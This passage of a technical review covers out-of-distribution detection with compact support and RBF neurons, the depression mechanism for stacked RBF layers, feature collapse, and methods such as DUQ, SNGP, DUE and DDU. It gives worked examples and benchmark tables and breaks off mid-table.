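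Mou also added a class to a network, using the fact that its neurons output zero far from the training data. A network with 20 compact support neurons first learned to separate two species of iris, plotted in two dimensions. Mou then took three flowers of a third species, which lay far from the first two species, and placed one new neuron at their average position. The neuron started with the average R of the existing ones and fed a new output, so the scores of the two original classes didn't change. Its ball shrank as α rose to 1 and grew again when training continued at α = 1.

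### The gradient bound

*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* argues that a network's output must not change too fast as inputs move away from the training data, and adds a training penalty to limit the rate of change. Barbu and Mou prove that their neuron has a bounded slope without any penalty. Inside the ball, its gradient is w − αx, whose squared length is at most α²R_α².

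The derivation drops a factor of 2. The derivative of ‖x‖² is 2x and that of 2w · x is 2w, so the gradient is 2w − 2αx. The slope can be twice as large as the published bound, and the squared bound should be four times larger:

‖∇f‖² ≤ 4α²R_α² = 4(α²R + ‖w‖²(1 − α²))

At α = 1, the published bound limits the slope of the neuron in the table to 1, but its output falls from 0.19 at a distance of 0.9 from the centre to 0 at a distance of 1, an average slope of 1.9. During peer review, a referee asked Barbu and Mou how the last step of the derivation followed, but they and the referee didn't discuss the derivative.

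The correction leaves their conclusion intact. The slope is still finite, and small weights or a small R still reduce it, as does an α near 1 when R is small. However, the bound covers only one neuron as a function of its input features. The slope of the whole network also depends on the output weights and on how fast the extracted features change with the image. Barbu and Mou point out that a limited slope isn't enough for novelty detection, because a function can change slowly and still reach high confidence far from the data.

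### The approximation theorem

Their second theorem states that a network with one layer of these neurons, given enough of them, can approximate as closely as desired every function h for which the integral of |h|ᵖ over the whole space is finite, for any p ≥ 1. This excludes a function that equals 1 everywhere. The approximation error is the same kind of integral, so the network can still be far off in small regions.

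The proof works by choosing each neuron's R so that the layer becomes an RBF network. Park and Sandberg (1991) had already shown, in *Universal Approximation Using Radial-Basis-Function Networks*, that RBF networks can approximate such functions even if all their neurons have the same width.

The theorem as printed is too restrictive because it fixes both α and a constant R₀, which gives every ball the radius √(R₀/α). Park and Sandberg's neurons also share a width, but that width can be chosen freely, and Kůrková and Kainen (2014) note that the proof uses arbitrarily small widths.

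With a fixed radius, the claim is false for p = 1. In one dimension with α = 1 and R₀ = 1, each neuron is a bump, max(0, 1 − (x − w)²). For k ≈ 4.493, the integral of a bump times cos(kx) is zero wherever the bump is centred, so it is also zero for every weighted sum of bumps. The integral is not zero for a bump half as wide centred at zero, so weighted sums of the wider bumps cannot approximate the narrower one arbitrarily closely.

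The printed conditions have two smaller gaps. The article allows any activation that is continuous, increasing and never negative, but some of these don't decay fast enough for the integrals to exist. Mou adds the missing requirement. R₀ must also be positive for ReLU, because at R₀ = 0 every neuron outputs zero everywhere. Giving each neuron its own R, as the trained networks do, removes the fixed-radius problem.

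Even when corrected, the theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist. It doesn't limit the number of neurons or show that training will find those weights. Barbu and Mou cite it to support their claim that the network fits familiar data as well as a standard one does, but their own networks became less accurate as α approached 1. The theorem is also irrelevant to novelty detection, because a network that can approximate almost any function can also approximate one that is confident in a region without training data.

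### Tiny volumes and real features

Because accuracy suffers near α = 1, Barbu and Mou stop earlier on real images, when the balls are still wide. They argue that this is safe because the features have 512 to 1,024 dimensions, where the balls fill an extremely small part of the space and a novel input is unlikely to land in one.

A disc that just fits inside a square fills 79% of it, but a ball that just fits inside a 512-dimensional cube fills only about 10⁻⁵³⁴ of it. Shrinking the radius by 10% reduces the disc's area by 19% but divides the ball's volume by about 10²³.

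The volume of the balls determines how often novel inputs land in one only if the features of those inputs are spread evenly through the space. Most familiar test images land in at least one ball, even though the balls are tiny, because the images' features are concentrated where the training features were. The features of novel inputs may be concentrated there too.

How far real features depart from an even spread can be estimated from the neuron's formula. For a feature vector of length 1 at an angle θ to w, the neuron is active when

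cos θ > α(1 + ‖w‖² − R) / (2‖w‖)

The right-hand side is smallest when ‖w‖² = 1 − R, so cos θ must exceed α√(1 − R) whatever the length of w. When features have length 1, each ball therefore covers a circular patch of a sphere, as the neurons in Reilly, Cooper and Elbaum's 1982 classifier did. With α = 0.7 and R = 0.01, the patch extends at most 46 degrees from the direction of w.

In 512 dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to w, and fewer than one in 10⁷⁴ falls within 46 degrees of it. If novel features pointed in random directions, even a network with millions of neurons would practically never respond to one. But when Barbu and Mou tested a network trained on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 images, about 60% of the images produced a non-zero output at α = 0.7. The volume argument fails badly for these images, which resemble the training classes.

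One reason is that features may use far fewer dimensions than they have. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers with 2,048 features, each on a single kind of image. The features' effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry most of the variation, was 8.1 for satellite photographs and 5.2 for images of colon tissue. In eight dimensions, shrinking a ball's radius by 10% removes only 57% of its volume. They argue that training suppresses the remaining directions for both novel and familiar inputs, because these directions don't help tell the classes apart. In nearly every test, the features of novel inputs still extended slightly further into these directions on average. The effective rank was much higher for photographs of rocks and of household waste, which varied more within each class.

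An uneven spread can also make detection easier. In *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, Liu and Qin (2023) compared the features of CIFAR-10 images and house numbers in a standard classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 features, measured from their mean, clustered around the weight vectors of their classes. The house-number features lay apart from these clusters and closer to the origin.

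Short feature vectors activate a compact support neuron less easily. With ‖w‖ = 1, α = 0.7 and R = 0.01, a vector of length 0.5 must lie within 30 degrees of w, compared with 46 degrees for one of length 1. But Liu and Qin's finding may not apply to Barbu and Mou's layer, because their normalisation moves the origin to the mean of the training features. Whether novel inputs fall inside the balls depends on the feature extractor and has to be measured.

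### Why test error rises as α nears 1

On the image datasets, Barbu and Mou found that the training and test errors stayed flat at first, then began to rise at a value of α that differed between datasets. They attribute the rise to the large distances between examples in high-dimensional feature spaces.

A simple model of one class shows the effect. Every feature vector has length 1. Half of its squared length comes from a part that the whole class shares, and the other half from individual variation spread over hundreds of directions. Any two examples are about 1 apart, and each is about 0.71 from the class centre. At α = 1, a ball around the centre needs a radius of about 0.71 to cover the class, which is about seven times the starting radius of 0.1.

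Adding neurons wouldn't solve this. Placing a small ball on every training example could bring the training error to zero, but a new example of the class would still be at a distance of about 1 from every ball. In the plane, by contrast, new points usually fall close to old ones.

The same model explains why the error can stay flat before it rises. Each example lies at about 45 degrees to the class centre, so a neuron pointing at the centre with R = 0.01 can cover the class until α reaches about 0.71. Above that value, the neuron loses almost the whole class at once, because all the examples are at nearly the same angle. Real classes are less uniform, so their examples drop out more gradually.

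Training can respond by increasing R or moving the balls, but an example that has left every ball has all-zero logits and no longer influences the weights or the radii. Other examples may happen to move a ball back over it. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large parameters, makes recovery harder if it also applies to R, because it keeps shrinking the balls.

### Exact zero and gradual decay

A Gaussian RBF neuron's output never reaches zero, so it still carries some information about distant inputs. With β = 1, the output is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ at a distance of 6 and 5 × 10⁻²² at a distance of 7, so a detector can rank the two inputs by distance. With compactly supported neurons, any two inputs outside every support ball both score exactly zero, so the detector can't rank them.

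The effect of these ties depends on the metric. AUROC counts a tied pair as half. If 5% of familiar and 40% of novel inputs score zero, 2% of the pairs are tied, which lowers AUROC by at most one percentage point. FPR@95 can worsen far more. If more than 5% of familiar inputs score zero, a threshold that accepts 95% of them can't be above zero, so it also accepts every novel input that scores zero. This could happen with the CIFAR-10 network at α = 0.7, because Barbu and Mou report only that no more than 10% of familiar images score zero.

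When all the logits are zero, the classes are tied, so the predicted class is also arbitrary. An RBF network given the same input assigns the classes nearly equal probabilities, but its largest logit can still identify the right class. A compact support network therefore rejects an in-distribution input that falls just outside the balls and cannot classify it either.

A detector could avoid the ties by using the value inside the maximum, α(R_α² − ‖x − w/α‖²), before the neuron cuts it off at zero. This value is negative outside the ball and keeps falling with distance, so the largest one across the neurons would still rank inputs for which every neuron outputs zero. Barbu and Mou's score, however, uses only the network's final outputs.

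During training, distant examples affect the two kinds of neuron in nearly the same way. A neuron that outputs exactly zero for an example gets no correction from it, and the correction a Gaussian neuron gets from an example at a distance of 6 is too small to matter.

Exact zeros are an advantage when many neurons contribute to each logit. Small outputs from many Gaussian neurons can add up, but a weighted sum of exact zeros is always zero. If every neuron in a compact support layer outputs zero, the detector can flag the input without a tuned threshold.

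## Stacked local layers and the class represented by zero

Barbu and Mou's network has a single local layer. One layer is enough in theory, by Park and Sandberg's theorem, but ordinary networks improved greatly once researchers stacked many layers, each using the previous layer's features. Stacking local layers creates a problem for novelty detection, because a layer whose neurons are all inactive outputs the zero vector, and the next layer can learn to assign that vector to a familiar class.

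### Deep networks of RBF neurons

*DeepLABNet* (Hryniowski and Wong, 2019) says that interest in RBF networks waned because they are difficult to build into deep networks in a tractable and stable way. Its networks apply radial basis functions to each number in a feature vector separately. A neuron that does this, such as exp(−(w · x − c)²), is active along an endless strip of the plane, so it isn't local.

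In *Learning in Deep Radial Basis Function Networks*, Wurzberger and Schwenker (2024) stacked radial basis function (RBF) neurons, which measure distance to a centre. Their image classifier has six layers of RBF neurons applied to small patches, followed by a layer of 128 RBF neurons and a softmax output. They placed each layer's centres with k-means, which finds the middles of clusters, and trained the whole network by backpropagation. The classifier got 99.5% of MNIST digits right but only 80.7% of CIFAR-10 images, where the best networks exceed 99%.

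Wurzberger and Schwenker were interested in accuracy and treated vanishing activations as a nuisance. They averaged the distances over a layer's input channels instead of summing them, because the activations would otherwise tend to zero as the number of channels grew.

### How a class ends up at zero

Khanna and colleagues started from this design and found that it lost the single-layer network's ability to detect novel inputs. Training placed centres near all classes but one, though they had expected centres near every class in every layer. Examples of the remaining class activated nothing, so the hidden layers mapped them to the zero vector, and a later layer put a centre at zero to recognise them. Khanna and colleagues call this a zero-mapped class.

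A small network with three classes shows the effect. Classes A, B and C lie around (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3). The first layer has two RBF neurons with β = 1, one centred on A and one on B, and passes their activations on unchanged. The second layer has one RBF neuron per class with β = 5, centred at (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0, 0) for C.

| Input | First layer | Output A | Output B | Output C |
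|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0), from class A | (0.96, 0.0004) | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| (0, 3), from class C | (0.0001, 0.0000) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| (100, 100), novel | (0, 0) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The network classifies all the familiar inputs correctly, so the training loss is close to zero. The novel input activates neither first-layer neuron, so it lands exactly on the centre for C and gets a slightly higher confidence than either familiar input.

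Far from the training data, the first layer's activations vanish, so a weighted sum of them without a bias would also be zero. A second RBF layer, however, can respond strongly to the zero vector if one of its centres is at or near zero. Compact support neurons would have the same problem if another RBF layer followed them, since their outputs are exactly zero far from the data.

Training doesn't penalize this solution, because being far from both A and B perfectly predicts class C among the training examples. The mistake shows up only on novel inputs.

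### Keeping a silenced input silent

The first part of Khanna and colleagues' remedy is the loss. Like Padhy and colleagues, they train a separate yes/no output for each class. Their last layer has one RBF neuron per class, whose output lies between 0 and 1 and is used directly as the probability of that class. This alone doesn't prevent a class from being mapped to zero. The small network above already has this kind of output, and its loss on the example from class C is only 0.01.

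The main part of the remedy is the depression mechanism, which carries a record of inactivity from layer to layer. Let mₗ be the largest activation in layer l, and let r be a constant slightly above 1. The depression factor starts at D₀ = 1 and changes at each layer:

Dₗ = mₗ × min(r Dₗ₋₁, 1)

Each layer also multiplies all its activations by min(r Dₗ₋₁, 1). If an input activates nothing in one layer, D falls to nearly zero, and so do all activations in later layers, including the output layer.

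In the example, the novel input has D₁ = exp(−19,409), so all three outputs are now zero. But the example from class C has D₁ = 0.0001, so its correct output also falls from 1.00 to 0.0001, and its loss rises from 0.01 to 9.0. Training can now reduce this loss by placing a first-layer centre on class C. With a third neuron at (0, 3), D₁ for this example is 1 and its correct output returns to 1.00, while the outputs for the novel input stay at zero. If the new neuron's activation has a weight of zero in the features, those of class C may remain at (0, 0), because D now separates class C from an inactive layer.

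The recovery constant r compensates for the small loss in D at every layer, which occurs because familiar inputs rarely sit exactly on a centre. Without recovery, a largest activation of 0.95 in each of three hidden layers would multiply the output by 0.86. With r = 1.05, the value given in the paper, the multiplier is 0.99. For an input whose largest activation is 0.001 in the first layer, three recovery steps raise the factor only to 0.0012. The published code sets r to 1.1 by default.

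### Very wide neurons

Training got around the depression mechanism by widening some neurons. If the nearest centre is at distance d from an example, then D₁ = exp(−βd²), which contributes −log D₁ = βd² to the loss. Moving the centre closer reduces this term, but so does lowering β, which widens the neuron. Khanna and colleagues found that training gave each layer at least one neuron with a very small β.

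In the small network, a spare neuron at the origin with β = 10⁻⁶ outputs nearly 1 for class C. It still outputs 0.98 at (100, 100), so the novel input there keeps its depression factor, and the network again assigns it to class C with full confidence. One such neuron per layer is enough to disable the mechanism.

To close this loophole, Khanna and colleagues borrowed a property of the Gaussian distribution, whose peak gets lower as the curve gets wider. They first multiplied each activation by β, but this made training unstable. They then used the ratio of β to its value before training, β₀:

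s = (β/β₀) exp(−βd²)

The ratio starts at 1 for every neuron, so the penalty has no effect at first and the centres have time to move. The loss term becomes βd² − log(β/β₀), which is smallest at β = 1/d². The example from class C is at a distance of 3 from the spare neuron. With β₀ = 1, the best width gives it an activation of only 0.04. Moving a centre onto the class gives an activation of 1, so widening is no longer the better solution.

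A neuron that becomes narrower than it started has a ratio β/β₀ above 1, so its activation can also exceed 1. If β is ten times β₀ in one layer, a neuron there can raise a depression factor of 0.1 back to 1. The mechanism therefore reliably suppresses inputs whose activations have practically vanished, but a later layer could still restore an input that an earlier one had only weakened.

On the first pass through the network, Khanna and colleagues run k-means clustering on a batch of training examples at each layer and use the cluster centres as the neurons' starting centres. To set the starting widths, they measure the distance from each example to its nearest centre and from each centre to its nearest example, take the 95th percentile of each set of distances, and call the larger value d. At least 95% of the examples measured are therefore within d of a centre. Every neuron in the layer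 starts with β = 4/d², so an example at distance d from its nearest centre activates that neuron at only exp(−4), or about 0.02.

### Results on moons and digits

For a first test, Khanna and colleagues added a shifted copy of the two moons, which gave four classes and 1,000 training points. The network had two hidden layers of 50 RBF neurons each and four output neurons. With the full remedy, it classified more than 99.5% of training and test points correctly, and its confidence was high only near the moons.

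Another version, trained with the separate yes/no losses but without the depression mechanism, was confident in wide regions around the moons. It assigned points far from all of the moons to one class with high confidence, as the explanation of the zero-mapped class predicts. The evidence is two coloured maps of the plane, without detection scores, and it doesn't test the recovery constant or the width penalty separately.

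The MNIST network had three hidden layers of 200 RBF neurons and ten output neurons, and took the 784 pixel values as input. It classified more than 97.5% of the test digits correctly. Khanna and colleagues tested detection on Fashion-MNIST and on KMNIST, a set of cursive Japanese characters in the same image format. AUROC was 0.95 on both, and FPR@95 was 0.32 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.35 on KMNIST. Many of the novel images had a confidence near zero, but the errors came from those whose confidence overlapped with that of the digits.

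Hein and colleagues' ordinary ReLU classifier, using softmax confidence alone, had a higher AUROC on Fashion-MNIST than Khanna and colleagues' network and made fewer mistakes on the digits. Khanna and colleagues attribute their network's shortfall to its small number of layers and its lack of convolutions, which let a network recognise the same local pattern anywhere in an image. The MNIST result shows that a stack of RBF layers can learn and still respond weakly to many novel images, but it doesn't show an advantage over ReLU layers.

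### Vanishing gradients and frozen feature extractors

More layers might help, but the depression mechanism makes deep networks hard to train. Each layer multiplies the signal by a number that is usually between 0 and 1, and backpropagation multiplies the gradients by similar numbers. Khanna and colleagues compare this to the vanishing gradients of older networks with S-shaped activations.

At the starting widths, the signal can fade quickly. An example at half the distance d from its nearest centre activates that centre's neuron at exp(−1), or 0.37. If this happens in every layer and r = 1.05, three hidden layers multiply the output by 0.06 and nine by 0.0002. The logarithm in the loss partly offsets this by turning the product into a sum. But the features shrink along with the depression factor, so the weights that combine them receive smaller corrections in each successive layer.

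For photographs, Khanna and colleagues therefore used a frozen, pretrained network to compute features for every training image, then trained a stack of four or five RBF layers on those features. The pretrained networks were ordinary image classifiers and two general-purpose models, CLIP and DINOv2. With features from CLIP and DINOv2, the RBF layers detected novel images better than softmax confidence in every benchmark test.

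This solution works only if the extractor's features separate the familiar classes from each other and keep novel inputs apart from familiar ones. Khanna and colleagues expected classifiers to fail the second condition more often, because of feature collapse. They chose the general-purpose models hoping these would be less prone to it, but noted that they knew of no study comprehensive enough to settle the question.

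To test whether additional layers help, Khanna and colleagues trained stacks of one to four RBF or ReLU layers on CLIP features of CIFAR-10 images. As layers were added, AUROC on both near and far OOD images rose slightly for the RBF networks and fell for the ReLU networks. Accuracy on familiar images was similar. The researchers suggest that the ReLU layers may themselves have caused feature collapse by mapping novel features onto those of the training classes.

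The RBF networks differed from the ReLU networks in loss, output and initialisation as well, and the ReLU networks used softmax confidence as their score. Padhy and colleagues improved detection just by replacing softmax with separate yes/no outputs, so the type of neuron may explain only part of the difference in detection. The experiment also didn't test stacked RBF layers without the depression mechanism, so it doesn't show how much the mechanism contributes on real images.

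With only one layer, an RBF network measures the distance from the CLIP features to one centre per class, and the depression factor plays no role. Since this worked nearly as well as four layers, most of the detection performance on CIFAR-10 must come from the CLIP features and the distances to the class centres.

### Later deep local networks

Two groups returned to stacked RBF layers in 2026, for purposes other than novelty detection. Schliebitz, Tapken and Atzmueller (2026), in *Radial Basis Function Networks as Projection Heads in Self-Supervised Learning*, used them to train feature extractors without labels. Such training usually adds a small network on top of the extractor and discards it afterwards. Schliebitz et al. built this network from two to four RBF layers, each preceded by an ordinary weighted sum.

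Schliebitz and colleagues found that three layers worked better than two on average, and that a fourth added little. Gaussians worked best among the four radial functions they tried, while functions that grow with distance or fade slowly sometimes made training collapse. The best RBF versions came within about half a percentage point of the standard design in average accuracy. This comparison favours the RBF versions, because they picked the best results from 216 RBF runs per dataset but only nine runs of the standard design.

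In *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026) add a new neuron to every layer for each example in every training step. Each neuron is centred on the example's input to that layer, and its output weights come from the error on that example. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, these networks were more accurate than fixed-size, non-convolutional networks trained with Adam, a standard optimiser. The best fixed-size networks, trained with newer optimisers, matched or beat them.

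Their hidden layers avoid the zero vector by adding each layer's output to its input:

e ← e + g(norm(e))

Here e is the feature vector, g is the layer of RBF neurons, and norm rescales a vector to a standard length. If no neuron responds, g outputs zero and e passes through unchanged. An inactive layer therefore doesn't make the next one inactive, and no class has to share the zero vector with novel inputs. The output layer lacks this shortcut, so its scores can still vanish.

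However, the rescaling limits how far apart inputs can be. An image made 10,000 times brighter has the same rescaled vector as the original, so the first layer responds identically to both. Rescaled vectors can be at most twice the standard length apart, so a wide enough neuron responds to everything. Schlegel and colleagues also tested a version that divides the activations by their total. It was slightly more accurate than the RBF version, but its response never fades because the resulting values always add up to 1.

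Storing every example takes a lot of memory, so Schlegel and colleagues also tried adding a neuron only when an input is further than a set distance from every existing centre. In a short training run on CIFAR-10, this kept most of the accuracy with a much smaller network. They used the rule to save memory, but a detector could apply the same distance test after training to flag novel inputs.

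## Feature collapse: when novel inputs land among familiar features

A local layer on top of a feature extractor compares feature vectors rather than images, so it responds weakly to a novel input only if the extractor maps that input far from the features of familiar ones. Training to classify doesn't require this, because the loss depends only on the training examples. Feature collapse occurs when the extractor maps a novel input to the same features as a familiar one.

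### A value that the label doesn't depend on

*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* uses inputs made of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, to illustrate the problem. Each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of x₁, apart from occasional random errors, so the best possible classifier uses only x₁. Should a detector flag the input (1, 1000)?

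When an input's second value, x₂, is a thousand standard deviations from the mean, the right response depends on what x₂ measures. If it is a medical measurement, such a value matters and the detector should flag it, but the classifier is right to ignore x₂ if it is the surface temperature of a distant planet. The training labels are identical in both cases, so they can't determine whether the input should be flagged.

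Suppose the extractor has learned f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and a compact support neuron has its centre at the feature value 1 and a radius of 1. The neuron is active only for feature values between 0 and 2, but the inputs that produce those values form a strip that extends without limit in the x₂ direction. The input (1, 1000), for example, maps to the neuron's centre and produces its largest output.

Image classifiers discard far more information. Barbu and Mou's CIFAR-10 network reduces 3,072 pixel values to 512 features. Wherever the network computes each feature as a fixed weighted sum of the pixels, the image can change in at least 2,560 independent directions without changing any feature. A good classifier has to discard many differences, such as those in lighting or camera noise. Feature collapse happens when it also discards the differences that make an image novel.

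Barbu and Mou acknowledge this gap only in general terms, saying that some novel inputs will get large scores if the familiar and novel distributions overlap.

### One centre per class

The 2020 paper proposes deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which combines a local output with a penalty meant to prevent feature collapse. "Deterministic" means that one network with fixed weights produces the uncertainty estimate in a single pass. The main alternative at the time was an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks.

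For each class c, DUQ multiplies the feature vector f(x) by a learned matrix W_c and compares the result with a centre e_c:

K_c = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

n is the number of coordinates of the centre, and σ is a length scale that sets the width. With σ = 0.1, the value used for images, an input that lands 0.1 from the centre in every coordinate gets an output of 0.61, and one that lands 0.3 away in every coordinate gets 0.01. The class with the largest output is the prediction, and that output is the detection score. Each class has its own matrix, so a feature that matters for one class can have no effect on the output for another.

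The loss treats each K_c as a separate yes/no probability, as in Padhy and colleagues' networks. It pulls an example towards the centre of its own class and pushes it away from the other centres.

DUQ keeps two running totals for each class, a count N_c and a sum m_c of the transformed features W_c f(x). After each batch of training examples, it updates them and recomputes the centre:

N_c ← γN_c + (1 − γ) × (number of examples of class c in the batch)
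m_c ← γm_c + (1 − γ) × (sum of their transformed features)
e_c = m_c / N_c

With γ = 0.999, a typical batch moves the centre only about 0.1% of the way towards the batch's average. If the network's weights stayed fixed, the centres would settle where they minimise the loss. Because the weights change too, the centres would drift apart indefinitely if DUQ did not also penalise large weights.

### The two-sided gradient penalty

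Nothing so far affects where novel inputs land. DUQ therefore adds a penalty on how fast its outputs change with the input:

λ(‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)²

The gradient ∇ₓ measures how the sum of the class outputs responds to small changes in each pixel, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the gradient has length 1. It rises when the outputs barely change and when they change too fast, which would hurt performance on new images of the kinds seen in training.

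A one-sided version, λ max(0, ‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1), penalises only gradients with norm above 1. A constant function has a gradient of zero, so its one-sided penalty is zero, while its two-sided penalty is λ.

The DUQ paper compares training with no penalty, a one-sided penalty and a two-sided penalty on the two moons dataset, using a small network and 1,000 training points. Without a penalty, the network was certain very far from the data. The one-sided penalty didn't help, and patches of high certainty still stuck out from the moons. With the two-sided penalty, certainty was high along the moons and low elsewhere. These results are shown only as coloured maps, without detection scores.

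The image experiments used AUROC to measure how well two networks rejected unfamiliar inputs. One network was trained to classify the clothes in Fashion-MNIST and had to reject MNIST digits, the reverse of the boot example. The other was trained on CIFAR-10 and had to reject house numbers.

| Method | Clothes against digits | CIFAR-10 against house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One softmax network | 84.3% | 90.6% |
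| DUQ without the penalty | 94.8% | 86.1% |
| DUQ with the penalty | 95.5% | 92.7% |
| Ensemble of five softmax networks | 86.1% | 93.3% |

On clothes, nearly all of the gain came from the local output. The penalty added 0.7 points at its best strength, λ = 0.05, but at λ = 1 it reduced AUROC to 93.4%, lower than without the penalty.

On CIFAR-10, the local output alone did worse than softmax, and the penalty added 6.6 points. DUQ's developers suspect that images within a CIFAR-10 class vary more, so training has to pull more diverse images onto the same centre. That would make collapse more likely. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2%. They expected a drop, because a network that must respond to every change in the input also responds to irrelevant ones.

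They chose λ without using the test datasets of novel images. For clothes, they used a third dataset, of printed letters. For CIFAR-10, they used only familiar images and picked the λ at which the score best separated correct from incorrect predictions.

### Why the penalty's success is hard to explain

The penalty controls the slope of a single number, so it ensures sensitivity along only one direction at each input. In the example with x₁ and x₂, the function g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ has the gradient (1, 0), whose length is 1 everywhere, so it would incur no penalty. Yet it gives (1, 1000) and (1, 0) the same value.

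*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* calls its argument for the penalty speculative. It says the penalty has no effect in directions perpendicular to the gradient, so collapse still seems mathematically possible. It also says that explaining the penalty's benefit needs more work.

The penalty's effect on familiar examples may be part of the explanation. The slope of exp(−d²) is zero at d = 0, so an example exactly at its class centre has a gradient close to zero and incurs almost the full penalty. This discourages the network from mapping every familiar image of a class to a single point. An extractor that preserves differences within a class may also preserve some of the differences between novel and familiar images, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

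DUQ's developers also tried two other, more direct remedies. Penalising the gradient of the features worked on the two moons dataset but gave inconsistent results on images, partly because they could only estimate that gradient from random samples. A reversible feature extractor, which can't map two different inputs to the same features, also worked on two moons. On images, they couldn't get both good accuracy and good uncertainty estimates from it, and concluded that an important reason image classifiers work is that they discard information.

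Barbu and Mou criticise DUQ for relying on a speculative argument and point out that their own neurons have zero gradient away from the training examples. But DUQ's penalty is meant to constrain the extractor, and a zero gradient in the layer above does not stop the extractor from mapping a novel image into one of the balls.

### The bi-Lipschitz condition

Later methods aim for a stronger property called distance awareness, which ties distances between features to distances between inputs. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, state it as a bi-Lipschitz condition. With ordinary straight-line distances, it requires that for every pair of inputs x and y,

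L₁‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − y‖

where L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The upper bound makes the extractor smooth, so that a small change to an image can't move its features far. The lower bound makes it sensitive, so that different images can't share the same features.

The upper bound alone permits total collapse. A constant function satisfies it for any L₂, and f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ satisfies it with L₂ = 1. The lower bound rules out both functions. For example, the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000) are 1,000 apart, so with L₁ = 0.1 their features must be at least 100 apart.

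The lower bound would also extend the guarantee of compact support from features to images. If a neuron is active only within a ball of radius r in feature space, any two inputs that activate it have features less than 2r apart. With the lower bound, the inputs themselves would be less than 2r/L₁ apart, so the neuron's active region in input space would also be bounded.

DUQ's gradient penalty is slow to train with. One pass through CIFAR-10 took 103 seconds, compared with 27 without the penalty and 21 for softmax. A cheaper approach combines residual connections with spectral normalisation. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, giving x + g(x). Spectral normalisation rescales a layer's weight matrix so that it can't stretch any vector by more than a factor c. Since ReLU doesn't increase distances, g then satisfies ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ c‖x − y‖, and the triangle inequality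 gives

(1 − c)‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖(x + g(x)) − (y + g(y))‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − y‖

The lower bound comes from the residual connection, because g can't fully cancel the copy of x that passes through as long as c is below 1. Without the connection, spectral normalisation provides only the upper bound.

The bounds multiply from layer to layer. With c = 0.5 and twelve layers, L₁ is 0.5¹², or about 0.0002, and L₂ is 1.5¹², or about 130. Although L₁ is positive, two inputs that activate the same neuron could still be more than 8,000 times the neuron's radius apart.

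In practice, even this guarantee is missing. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) set c to 3 for CIFAR-10 because that was the lowest value that didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. At c = 3, the lower bound is negative, so it rules out nothing. For most convolutions, they could only estimate the stretching factor from below, so the true factor may be higher. They also found that batch normalisation layers stretch some features up to twelvefold, and constrained those layers too.

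The network also reduces 3,072 pixel values to 640 features, so L₁ can't be positive over the whole input space. van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that the downsampling steps aren't bi-Lipschitz and that nothing guarantees the resulting uncertainty is correct. Any benefit from the constraint therefore has to be shown experimentally.

### Gaussian process outputs: SNGP and DUE

Two methods place a Gaussian process on top of such an extractor. A Gaussian process predicts a value from nearby training examples and gives a variance that measures the prediction's uncertainty. With a single noise-free training example of value v, the prediction at distance d in feature space is kv and its variance is 1 − k², where k = exp(−d²/2). The variance is 0 at the example, 0.63 at d = 1 and 0.98 at d = 2. Further out, the variance approaches 1 and the prediction approaches 0.

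An exact Gaussian process is too slow for large datasets because its computation time grows with the cube of the number of examples. The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), introduced by Jeremiah Liu and colleagues in 2020, replaces the kernel k with a fixed number of random cosine waves across the feature space. The prediction is a weighted sum of the waves, and the variance measures how poorly the training data determines that sum at a given input. Far from the data, the waves take combinations of values that no training example produced, so the variance is high.

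But SNGP computes its uncertainty from a fixed number of weights, so the growth of that uncertainty with distance from the data can disappear as the training set gets larger. van Amersfoort and colleagues tested SNGP on a one-dimensional problem with no training data between −3 and 3. Its uncertainty in the gap was high with 1,000 training points, but with a million it was as low there as among the data.

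Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE) summarises the training data with a small number of learned points in feature space and keeps the original kernel. Ten of these points were enough for CIFAR-10. Each point influences only the features near it, much as an RBF centre does. Uncertainty in a gap in the training data stayed about the same even with a million training points.

With this kind of output, training encourages collapse. The loss includes the log determinant of the matrix of kernel values for every pair of training examples. For two examples with kernel value k between them and no noise, the determinant is 1 − k². As their features merge, it falls to zero, which lowers the loss.

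van Amersfoort and colleagues drew the effect for two clusters of points in the plane. An unconstrained extractor squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and a marked point far from both clusters landed on top of one of them. An extractor with residual connections and spectral normalisation kept the point apart.

They then compared CIFAR-10 classifiers with and without the constraints, using two older designs with Gaussian process outputs. For one design, AUROC against house numbers rose from 49.8% to 95.9%, and for the other from 87.6% to 95.8%. An AUROC of 49.8% is no better than guessing, although that network classified 93.6% of familiar images correctly. However, the unconstrained networks used VGG-19, an older architecture without residual connections, and the constrained ones used a wide residual network, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from spectral normalisation and how much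 from the change of architecture.

### Leaving out the local output: DDU

Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether the special output layers of DUQ and SNGP were needed. Their method, deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation. It then fits one Gaussian per class to the training features and flags inputs whose features have low density under these Gaussians. The table gives AUROC for wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over 25 runs. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

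| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
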